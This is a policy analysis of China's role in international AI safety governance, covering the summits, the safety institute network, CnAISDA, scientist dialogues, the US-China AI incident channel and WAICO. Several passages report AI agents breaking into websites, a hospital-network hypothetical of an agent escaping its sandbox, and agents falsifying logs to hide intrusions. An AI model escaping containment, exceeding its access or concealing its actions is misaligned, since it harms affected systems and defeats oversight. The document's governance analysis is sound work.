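Britain's decision to invite China to the Bletchley summit was controversial. Some American officials reportedly opposed it, according to Elmgren and Guest's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* Singer's *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (2024) calls it the right decision and says that Chinese leaders have repeatedly praised the summit since. The declaration that China signed warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and promised to support an "internationally inclusive network" of research on frontier AI safety.

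The International Network of AI Safety Institutes had ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China had not signed the Seoul statement that proposed the network, and the United States did not invite the Chinese government to its first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024. It is unclear whether China refused to sign in Seoul or never received a serious offer to join.

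The network has since changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have tested AI agents together and, in February 2026, published points of agreement on automated testing. There is no sign that China has joined. A Chinese-hosted report from November 2026 describes the network as the work of "relevant bodies from several countries" and mentions no Chinese member, though its Chinese writers would have had good reason to mention one.

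China's most senior representative at these summits was Vice Premier Zhang, who led the delegation to Paris and ranked several steps above a vice minister. The delegation nevertheless kept a low profile, according to Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, whose author attended side events. China signed the summit's statement, while the United States and the United Kingdom refused. But the text focused on access, sustainability and development, so signing it required less of China than signing the Bletchley Declaration had.

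The New Delhi summit had a similarly broad agenda, and both China and the United States reportedly endorsed its declaration. The meeting fell in the week of the Lunar New Year, which may have reduced Chinese attendance.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are more demanding than any of these declarations. Signatories promise to publish a safety framework with risk thresholds, and Google DeepMind has published one. AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had kept this promise, though it called compliance elsewhere "patchy".

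Chinese scientists had a more substantial part in the International AI Safety Report, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and commissioned by the British government after the Bletchley summit. For the 2025 edition, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sat on the expert advisory panel, Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University was a senior adviser, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI helped write the report. These roles gave Chinese experts a chance to correct the text before publication, and so more influence over it than a minister has when signing a finished declaration.

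### How China created a counterpart

By 2024, several Chinese institutions were doing the work of an AI safety institute, but none had a mandate to represent the country. At a Beijing conference that June, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of a national institute after the American physicist Max Tegmark raised it. In July, Zhang and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, publicly called for one. The same month, the Communist Party leadership decided to establish an "AI safety supervision and regulation system", but did not say who would run it.

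Several groups then tried to become the national institute. Shanghai set up a local body in July, and Beijing followed in September with Zeng's Beijing-AISI, which hosted a meeting with the British institute in October. Websites claiming to represent a Chinese safety institute appeared before anyone had officially announced one.

The eventual solution avoided choosing a winner. CnAISDA, launched on 11 February 2025 at a side event of the Paris summit, brings together eight existing institutions:

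- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which are research organisations
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development, two institutes attached to the industry ministry

The last of these has done little on AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to provide administrative support or to represent industrial development among so many safety specialists. Beijing-AISI is not on the list, although Zeng takes part through the Academy of Sciences.

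Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, introduced CnAISDA abroad as China's equivalent of a safety institute and said it had government support. An official from the state planning agency later confirmed that support, according to AI Frontiers. CnAISDA's name varies with the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

In June 2025 CnAISDA appeared to have no staff, research team or budget of its own. The British institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA didn't test models itself, although several of its members did. Its website was only in English. Singer and colleagues concluded that its main job was to represent China in international discussions.

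The founding document makes some substantive proposals, including scientific agreement on "red lines", early warning thresholds for systems that could cause catastrophic harm, and an international panel to identify and assess risks. It also calls for ways to stop dangerous models from spreading, which is awkward for China because its leading developers publish their models' weights. Fu addressed this in a newspaper article, conceding that open models may be easier to misuse but arguing that their transparency makes problems easier to find.

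CnAISDA was more active in 2026. During the Shanghai AI conference on 18 July, it held a closed-door meeting on testing AI and protecting critical infrastructure. According to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), more than 70 people attended. They included members of conference delegations from the United Kingdom, the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India, as well as science officials from foreign embassies.

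Yao presented Tsinghua's work on safety benchmarks and automated testing, and named misuse, loss of control over long tasks and "cognitive erosion" as the main risks. Xu Jia of the Shanghai AI Laboratory described a model for grading how well an organisation manages AI safety. Participants also discussed whether countries could recognise each other's safety standards.

The institute that published this account belongs to Tsinghua and co-hosted the event. It does not say which visitors spoke for their governments. The technical work presented came from Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. CnAISDA says it will continue to "advance" research on testing and promote safety standards, which suggests a wider role than in 2025. But it still calls itself a collaborative network and has not announced a laboratory or its own programme for testing models before release.

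### Scientists without a mandate

Chinese and Western scientists had begun talking before Bletchley. In May 2023 several prominent Chinese academics, including Zeng, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The statement put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The most sustained channel is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of private meetings that end in a public statement. Yao is one of its main conveners, and Xue Lan, the Tsinghua policy scholar who advises the State Council, has signed several of the statements, as has Zeng. Western participants have included Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. They have gradually agreed on more specific proposals:

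- **Oxfordshire, October 2023.** The scientists called for coordinated global action on safety research and governance, to keep uncontrolled development from creating unacceptable risks.
- **Beijing, March 2024.** They proposed red lines for AI systems, covering unauthorised self-replication, power-seeking, deception, cyberattacks and help with making weapons.
- **Venice, September 2024.** They asked governments for emergency agreements between national safety authorities, a framework for stopping models that pass a certain level of risk, and money for independent research on verification. Singer thought these proposals unlikely to give China new military capabilities or reveal Western ones.
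- **London, April 2026.** They warned that AI's growing ability in tasks such as designing pathogens lowers the expertise a person needs to misuse biology.

IDAIS participants sign statements as individuals and cannot commit their governments or employers. The meetings matter more as a source of proposals that people close to government can take home. For example, CnAISDA's founding document included a call for red lines less than a year after the Beijing statement, and Yao and Xue were involved in both. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework also uses red lines. The wording could have reached these documents by other routes, but IDAIS is an obvious route.

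Other contacts are narrower. Fu's centre at Tsinghua has long held discussions with American think tanks on AI and national security. Singapore has worked with BAAI on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The network's members do the same kind of joint technical work, but this collaboration was arranged between two countries.

The same few people appear throughout these channels. Zeng advised the International AI Safety Report, signed IDAIS statements, helps lead CnAISDA and runs Beijing-AISI. Yao and Xue are nearly as active. Because they are prominent, foreigners can easily find a knowledgeable Chinese counterpart, but the number of meetings can make engagement look broader than it is.

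### Western experts in Chinese-hosted work

Foreign experts now also join AI safety discussions in China. CnAISDA held several well-attended panels with foreign experts at the Shanghai conference in 2025, and more foreign analysts came in 2026. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), to which some of these analysts contributed, covers AI safety along with chips and open models.

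The most substantial result is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, which the World Internet Conference published in November 2026. The conference is a Beijing-based organisation that grew out of an annual meeting the Chinese authorities began in 2014. Zeng co-led the project with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Contributors include Wendy Hall of the University of Southampton, staff of the British Standards Institution and the French non-profit SaferAI, and people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent.

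Ó hÉigeartaigh's title is limited evidence of his influence on the text, because all eleven members of the writing group work for Chinese institutions or the conference itself. The foreign contributors supplied "content or comments". None of the conclusions represents the official view of any country or institution.

The study assessed how well 24 countries are prepared for frontier AI risks. Thirteen are high-income, eight are upper-middle-income, and three are poorer.

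1. The researchers ask 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether it has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. They answer from public documents. Laws and institutions count if they existed on 31 August 2026, and actions such as enforcement count if they took place between January 2024 and that date.
2. They group the answers under 22 indicators and give the country a tier for each one, from S at the top through A, B and C to D.
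3. They treat S or A as a sign of "relatively stable arrangements". They do not add the tiers into a national score or rank the countries.

Some of the indicators are hard to meet. To reach S or A for controlling AI deployment, a country must have suspended, withdrawn or restricted a system since 2024, so an unused law isn't enough. Other indicators are easier to meet. For example, one condition for a high tier on standards is full membership of SC 42, which a country can hold while contributing very little.

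The writers found that most of the countries have set up institutions but lag in testing models, checking compliance and assigning responsibility:

| Area | Share of tiers that were S or A |
|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% |
| Monitoring, early warning and response | 44% |
| International cooperation and capacity building | 41% |
| Verification and compliance | 36% |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% |
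| Accountability, including open models and supply chains | 27% |

Each share covers every country and indicator in that area. For example, the four indicators for institutions give 96 tiers across the 24 countries, of which about 49 were S or A. On individual indicators, only five countries reached S or A for deployment controls, six for reporting incidents and near misses, and seven for sharing risk information and holding exercises across borders.

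The study recorded "No" whenever it found no evidence in the sources it searched. A country that tests models in private would therefore look less prepared than one that does the same tests and publishes them. The study acknowledges this problem. It also leaves out military AI, which it describes as an important part of the subject.

The report discusses extreme risks more openly than one might expect given its many corporate contributors. It says that work that could lead to artificial superintelligence should proceed cautiously until adequate safety and control are in place. Its evidence includes incidents disclosed by OpenAI and Anthropic, British government tests and the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Chinese and Western specialists are thus drawing on much of the same evidence, regardless of how much their governments cooperate.

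### Five explanations for the gap

Seventeen Chinese companies signed the domestic version of the company commitments, while three had signed the Seoul version by mid-2025. According to AI Frontiers, the two texts are very similar. Chinese laboratories test models for dangerous abilities, sometimes with British software, but the network of safety institutes runs its joint testing exercises without China.

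Exclusion by the hosts best explains China's absence from the network. Kenya was invited even though, like China, it had no safety institute in November 2024 and had not signed the Seoul statement, which are the reasons usually given for leaving China out. Washington's wider policy has also discouraged contact. In March 2025 the United States put BAAI on a trade blacklist, which restricts technology transfer and makes other exchanges legally uncertain, though it doesn't forbid them. A year later a leading AI conference barred some Chinese scholars from submitting papers, citing an American sanctions list. Chinese scientific societies then announced boycotts, according to Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance*.

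Exclusion is a poor explanation for the rest of China's record in these forums. Britain invited China to the Bletchley summit despite objections, and China has taken part in the later summits. The Seoul commitments were open to Chinese companies. Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax signed them, while DeepSeek and Alibaba could have signed but did not.

Another possibility is that **Beijing would rather work through the United Nations**. Its diplomats have said so for years, and CnAISDA's founding document names the UN as the central platform for discussing AI governance. This may explain why China puts more political effort into UN bodies than into safety institutes.

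China's actions fit the theory less well. Elmgren and Guest think Beijing clearly wants to keep a seat in Western-led groups, and the same founding document also gives safety institutes a role. CnAISDA was created to talk to those institutes. China has since gone outside the UN system by founding WAICO with 28 other countries, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). The UN secretary-general attended the signing ceremony, so Beijing evidently sees WAICO as compatible with the UN system. Given this record, China would probably join the network if the terms were right.

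Authority over AI safety in China was scattered across several bodies in 2024, which was a serious obstacle for foreign officials seeking a counterpart. They could have gone to CAICT or the Shanghai AI Laboratory to discuss tests for biological weapons. Elmgren and Guest recommended TC260 for safety standards. Officials needed the CAC to discuss rules on chatbots, but it also runs online censorship, which makes it an uncomfortable partner for a Western safety institute. Rivalry between Beijing and Shanghai made it even harder to name a single representative.

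Scattered authority explains the delay in 2024 much better than it explains China's absence from joint testing in 2026. Canada, France and India manage with the work of a safety institute divided among existing organisations, and Australia and Kenya joined the network's first meeting without having an institute at all. CnAISDA has since given foreigners a point of contact at Tsinghua, though it can't order a company to hand over a model for testing or promise that the CAC will accept a foreign test result.

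Language and publication habits affect how much of China's work outsiders can see. Many relevant standards and policy papers appear first in Chinese, the word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", and some developers keep their test results private. A foreign assessor who searches for public evidence, as in the 24-country study, may well miss this work.

However, language probably doesn't keep China out of meetings. The leading Chinese participants work easily in English, and CnAISDA even launched with an English-language website. Chinese researchers publish many of their technical papers in English, and Concordia AI summarises much of the official material. Foreigners underestimate the work done within China because of these habits, but better translation would not get China into a network it hasn't been invited to join.

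The last explanation is that **China does less on AI safety at home than it claims**, so the gap is smaller than it seems. CnAISDA's lack of staff in 2025 and the broken promises of the companies that signed in Seoul support this view. AI Frontiers found that CnAISDA and the wider Chinese system had taken little substantive action on risks that could affect the whole world. (Its article draws largely on its authors' earlier work and closely follows the Carnegie paper, so the two shouldn't count as independent findings.) The Singaporean broadcaster CNA reported in September 2026 that Chinese policymakers also tend to regard AI as a powerful technology they can govern, which may make them less eager for international help.

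MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects Chinese statements on extreme AI risk, including a warning that AI could eventually cause human extinction. MIRI, a Californian research institute, wants governments to agree to halt the development of superintelligence, so it has reason to look for encouraging signs. The statements are evidence that some influential people in China are worried, but not that anyone has tested a model or delayed a release.

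The Shanghai AI Laboratory's published tests are substantive, though, and the benchmarks Yao presented in 2026 continue that work. Other countries have also joined the network with limited domestic programmes. France joined before it announced its institute in January 2025, so a lack of finished work can't be what disqualified China.

The evidence suggests that China is absent from the network mainly because others excluded it, and that scattered authority within China made this easier in 2024. The small number of Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments has more to do with choices made in China. The domestic version of the commitments let companies satisfy their own authorities without publishing thresholds that foreigners could hold them to.

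### Engagement in late 2026

"Limited engagement" is too broad a description for late 2026. It no longer fits contact between experts, who meet regularly, cite the same evidence and now publish under joint leadership. It doesn't fit the summits very well either, since China signed in Paris when the United States and Britain would not. (Both summits since Seoul have also moved away from catastrophic risk, so attendance means less than it did at Bletchley.)

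The description is still accurate for technical cooperation between governments. The network's members can agree on how to run a test and then compare results, while Chinese laboratories learn about the method after it is published. Of the $11 million that the United States promised the network, $3.8 million was to come through USAID, the aid agency that the Trump administration has largely dismantled. But the network is still where several Western governments work out how to test advanced models.

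Five months after the network published its points of agreement on automated testing, CnAISDA's guests in Shanghai discussed many of the same questions. A joint test of one open-weight Chinese model would be a modest next step, since neither side would have to reveal secret weights. CnAISDA and the network's Western members do not appear to have tried this.

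## Government talks between the United States and China on AI risk

The network of safety institutes does not include China, but the American and Chinese governments have discussed AI risk directly, first in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. By the end of November, neither government had announced that the channel was working.

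### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The Geneva meeting covered technological risks and global governance, according to a Chinese state radio report relayed by 24 Chasa. Chinese officials said they would work with other countries, including the United States, on a global framework and standards for AI. They also protested against American restrictions on China's AI sector, and they still object to them.

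In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. No second round of the Geneva dialogue seems to have followed.

Donald Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the first two meetings together produced agreements to improve communication on AI risks. The specific arrangements date from September.

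Shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI at trade talks in New York. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Chinese officials had also described the Geneva talks under Biden as the first meeting of an intergovernmental dialogue, so the Trump administration seems to have started a new dialogue rather than continued Biden's.

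### The September texts

Bessent said that the United States had proposed the new mechanism (ETTV America, *美中官員先會面 貝森特*, 2026). The White House published its account of the summit late on 25 September, and the Chinese version appeared the next day. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the American text, and *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* (The Straits Times) quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's text.

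| | Chinese text | American text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | China-US AI Dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on AI's risks and benefits | Exchange views on SI's risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | In November | By November 2026 |
| Channel | For AI incidents | For SI incidents |

The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, instead of "artificial intelligence". Chinese officials kept using "artificial intelligence". On 28 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun spoke of the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. The two sides' wording is otherwise so close that officials probably negotiated one text and then changed the term.

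This makes little difference while American officials use "SI" as a synonym for AI. It could matter once somebody has to draft a definition. "Superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than any human, and on that reading the agents that broke into websites in 2026 wouldn't count. (SC 42 has a terminology standard that China has already adopted, so the two sides would not have to start from nothing.)

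A bigger problem is that neither government has defined "incident". Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other.

The governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI governance, in which China wants the United Nations to have a central role. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

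玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, published a fuller Chinese agenda in early October, citing people close to the negotiations. The two sides would first discuss how to classify and grade AI risks, including which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if a government failed to report. Third, China wanted to take full part in AI discussions and wanted more countries to be heard. The first two items are consistent with Bessent's account of the New York talks. He said the sides had agreed to discuss how to define major AI dangers such as uncontrollable agents. The third is hard to reconcile with Kratsios's position.

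### What the leaders said in November

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that he wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems but warned against illusions about their differences.

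The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen nine days later lasted about an hour and also had to cover trade, farm goods and Iran. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "prevent security risks associated with AI" and keep it under human control, according to the Xinhua account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump's public remarks around the summit were more hostile to rules, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". He also called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that people had to watch.

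After returning home, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent considered the agreement one of the main achievements of the trip.

The only public evidence for this understanding is Bessent's word. No written statement from the talks contains it, and Centrum.cz points out that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems. Xi may well have agreed with the principle at the talks. But the principle is much vaguer than the 2024 statement, because launching a nuclear weapon is a recognisable decision, while a "major military action" may involve thousands of smaller ones. Bessent's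 words could mean that a commander approves an operation once and lets software choose the targets, or that a commander must approve every strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* found no explanation from either government of how anyone would monitor compliance.

### Whether the November round took place

The leaders' meeting may not have been the promised round of the dialogue. On 24 November, five days after the meeting, Caixin published an opinion article by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, with a caption that still described the next round as set for November.

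The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed a meeting on 27 November, which officials were preparing under the trade consultation mechanism. No other news report seems to confirm the date, and neither government appears to have announced afterwards that the meeting happened. It may have taken place quietly, or officials may have postponed it. The newspaper's account may not be exact, since it also wrote that the sides had promised a round by the end of the year, whereas both official texts specify November.

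It is also unclear who attended the November talks, if they took place. He Lifeng and Bessent led the September talks, according to National Business Daily's report of the commerce ministry's briefing. For November, United Daily News wrote only that officials were still discussing the agenda and participants.

There is also no good evidence that the channel is ready. Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides had agreed to establish it, but they had already said so in September. Neither side has published a definition of an incident, named the offices at each end, or reported sending a message through it. They might keep some of this private even if the channel were ready.

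### What an incident channel needs

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent in November. At 9 p.m. on a Friday in California (1 p.m. on Saturday in Beijing), the agent gets out of its test environment and enters the network of a hospital in Chengdu. It copies some files but damages nothing. Several things have to go right for a warning to reach the hospital.

1. The company has to notice and tell its government. This may take a while. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to the Reuters reporting cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such rules the hospital may know about the break-in before Washington does.
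2. An American official has to decide whether this counts as an incident. Triolo thinks an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources would be a likely trigger, so the official would call. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. This hospital is still open, so under a threshold like that the official might not call.
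3. The official needs a named person to contact. In China the internet regulator, the police ministry and the national cybersecurity emergency centre could all claim the case. On the American side, the Treasury has led the talks but does not test AI models. Each government needs technical staff on duty at weekends, with the authority to pass a warning on.
4. There has to be a time limit. If the company has 24 hours to report and its government has another 12 to pass the report on, Beijing may hear nothing for 36 hours after the company discovers the break-in. Chinese investigators could have decided by then that American intelligence is attacking a hospital. A brief early notice, with the details to follow, would probably be safer.
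5. Both sides have to protect secrets. The hospital needs to know what addresses the agent is using and which software flaw it exploited. American agencies may want to keep that flaw to themselves. If China replies with details of the damage, it tells a rival which of its systems are weak. Triolo said the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

Even a prompt, detailed message might not persuade Beijing that the break-in was an accident. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that it was unclear how one government would assure the other that it was not under deliberate attack, The Straits Times reported. In the example, the company could announce the minute at which it will switch the agent off, and the hospital could see whether the intrusion stops. That would show that the caller controls the agent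 without revealing secrets, but it would not prove that nobody sent the agent on purpose.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would separate accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She told VOA that if an incident involved nuclear command systems, communication should reach both leaders quickly.

Officials could take parts of a definition of an AI incident from existing work. China's 2025 emergency guidelines already grade AI incidents by severity, and SC 42 has work on incident reporting. Officials could model regular meetings on those of the two navies, which have written rules for encounters at sea and in the air. Naval officers met in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai on 18–20 November to review how well they had followed those rules (Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*, 2026). The two countries have not yet agreed on rules for AI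 incidents that such meetings could review.

### From exchanging test methods to a common standard

To exchange "best practices," each side only has to describe what it does. Turning those descriptions into a standard, a single text that both can follow, would take a good deal of technical work.

The two governments could sensibly begin with tests of whether an agent can escape its sandbox, since both worry about this. American and Chinese testers would have to agree on the test conditions and on what counts as an escape. They could then run the test separately on the same open-weight model. If one laboratory recorded two escapes in a hundred attempts and the other recorded thirty, the instructions would probably be too loose, and the testers would have to find out where they had interpreted them differently. Once the results roughly agreed, the testers would have a method worth sending to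 SC 42.

A joint proposal would bring only two votes in the committee, but it would have a good chance of passing because few members would be likely to oppose a text that both Washington and Beijing supported. The two governments could also bypass the committee by writing the same method into their own rules. Developers selling in both markets would then have to use it, and other governments might copy it to save effort.

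China's required tests are a poor basis for a common testing method because they give so much weight to political content. Countries also have reason to keep test questions secret, since detailed questions about pathogens or cyberattacks could help someone cause harm, and developers could train their models to pass any test whose questions they knew. The most likely common standard would therefore describe how to run a test and report the result, and let each country choose its own sensitive questions and pass mark.

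Trump's opposition to global regulation does not rule out comparing test methods, because the methods can stay voluntary. In Caixin, Abiri proposes that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Washington would find that harder to accept, because it involves imposing duties on developers.

The discussion of risk grades may give China a better chance to influence the result, because its negotiators can offer TC260's existing scheme for grading AI risks as a draft. If American officials accepted some of the scheme's categories, China would have shaped an important definition without winning a ballot. There is no sign so far that they have accepted any.

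### Rivalry and the missing contact elsewhere

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had estimated that such rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing by the end of 2027. According to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, China's commerce ministry said the restrictions violated understandings between the two leaders and warned of countermeasures. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

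Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the modest results of September may be close to the most that the U.S.-China relationship allows. He argues that China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He still sees some value in the AI talks as a way to build confidence and help both governments understand the risks.

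The objection is much stronger against exchanging test methods than against the incident channel. A good test of cyberattack skills reveals some of what the testers know, and the American government has already used its tests of DeepSeek to argue against foreign AI, so neither side has much reason to share its best methods. Distrust is the reason for having an incident channel, because a Chinese official who distrusts American intentions is more likely to mistake an escaped AI agent for an attack. The two navies still met in Shanghai as planned in the same week as the new chip restrictions.

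The two governments can also require companies to report incidents, order a public laboratory to take part in a joint test, or put a method into law, which scientists cannot do through their dialogues. If the governments took such steps, the talks would partly make up for the contact China lacks in the network of safety institutes.

Talks with the United States could not fully replace Chinese membership in the network. Chinese testers would learn what American officials chose to share, but would still miss the methods that Britain, Japan and the other members develop together. A bilateral channel also would not help other countries. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government's health data portals, and nothing in the September agreement would have given Australia a warning.

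Because the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, it has senior leaders and a regular reason to meet, but it is also tied to tariffs. On 25 November Beijing was already responding to reports of new American tariffs, according to Africanews' *China pushes back against US plans for new tariffs* (2026). The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, a few weeks after Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami. If the truce lapses, the officials responsible for the AI dialogue will also be fighting over tariffs.

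## WAICO and China's preference for the United Nations

Most governments take no part in the talks between the United States and China or in the network of AI safety institutes. China has long argued that AI rules should come from the United Nations, where every country has a seat. But in July 2026 China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which is not a UN body.

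### From a UN proposal to a Shanghai headquarters

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. In it China asked for a larger voice for developing countries, objected to exclusive blocs, and supported talks under the UN about creating an international institution to govern AI.

In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, with American support, on helping developing countries acquire AI skills and infrastructure. China Today's *From solo to symphony* (2026), an opinion piece in state media, presents the initiative and the resolution as steps toward WAICO.

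Premier Li Qiang announced the 13-point Action Plan for Global AI Governance on 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published its own plan. According to ANSI, the Chinese plan calls for more dialogue between national standards bodies and for work through the ITU, ISO and the IEC. It also proposes a unified system of standards for computing power, and standards for the energy and water that AI consumes.

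On the same day, China proposed an organisation to coordinate AI cooperation and complement the UN's work. Xi promoted the idea at the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting that November, and Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that officials were stepping up preparations by June 2026. CGTN (2026), a state broadcaster, described the project as a response to developing countries' wish to close the AI gap. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July.

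China first supported talks on an institution under the UN but then founded one outside it, as the magazine Caixin noted in a report relayed by China Economic Review. The most likely reason is practical. A UN institution would have needed broad agreement, probably including that of the United States, whose officials reject global governance of AI. A separate treaty needed agreement only from the governments willing to sign it, and it let China choose the headquarters.

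### The founding agreement

The agreement establishes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Its task is to promote cooperation and global governance and keep AI development beneficial, safe and fair. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* adds that countries can take part whatever their political system or values, and that it is meant to help developing countries shape AI rules and technical standards.

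The RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) contains the clearest mention of standards. It lists "harmonizing technical standards" among WAICO's main functions, along with making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software. The RCC brings together communications authorities from former Soviet states, and six of WAICO's founding members belong to it. The wording is the RCC's and may not be the treaty's, and "harmonizing" could mean several things.

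WAICO might write its own standards, which would require committees and technical staff. It might endorse other bodies' documents, for example by recommending China's GB/Z 185 series to members that want rules for AI agents. Or it might only bring officials together to compare their national standards and remove conflicts. Endorsement would probably give China the most influence for the least work, because the documents already exist and SAMR is having many of them translated. But neither the ministry nor the RCC mentions a power to issue or endorse standards, and a role in harmonising standards doesn't imply that power.

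An endorsement might also matter in trade law. A WAICO member that based a product rule on a recommended Chinese standard could claim to be following an international one, which would give it some protection at the WTO. Other governments would dispute this, since the WTO's principles require an international standard to come from an open and transparent process. A Chinese national standard drafted by Chinese organisations would have trouble meeting that requirement, even if WAICO's members later endorsed it.

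The ministry's summary doesn't cover voting or funding, and both affect how far China could direct the organisation. If each member has one vote and a majority decides, the others could outvote China. If decisions need consensus, any member could block a recommendation, including one China wanted. Under either rule, a host country that pays most of the budget and supplies much of the staff will usually have considerable influence over the agenda.

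After signing a treaty, governments normally have to ratify or accept it before it takes effect. They notify a depositary, the government or institution that keeps the official text and records who has joined. China is the depositary for WAICO. Xinhua reported on 9 November that China had been the first to ratify the agreement, and quoted a foreign ministry spokesman who described the organisation as still being set up.

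Russia has since accepted the agreement by government decree, according to *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* on the Russian business site Klerk.ru. The article gives 26 November 2026 as the date the agreement takes effect, but later gives the same date for the decree, so Klerk.ru may have confused the two. China had only just become the first country to ratify, so the agreement could have taken effect that month only if it required very few ratifications.

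### Who joined and who stayed out

The foreign ministry named only some of the signatories. The full list of the original 29 below comes from Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up*. The site is known mainly for cars and is a weak source, but its list matches the regional totals in Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* and the six names the RCC gives. The later signatories come from Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

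| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Asia and the Middle East | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
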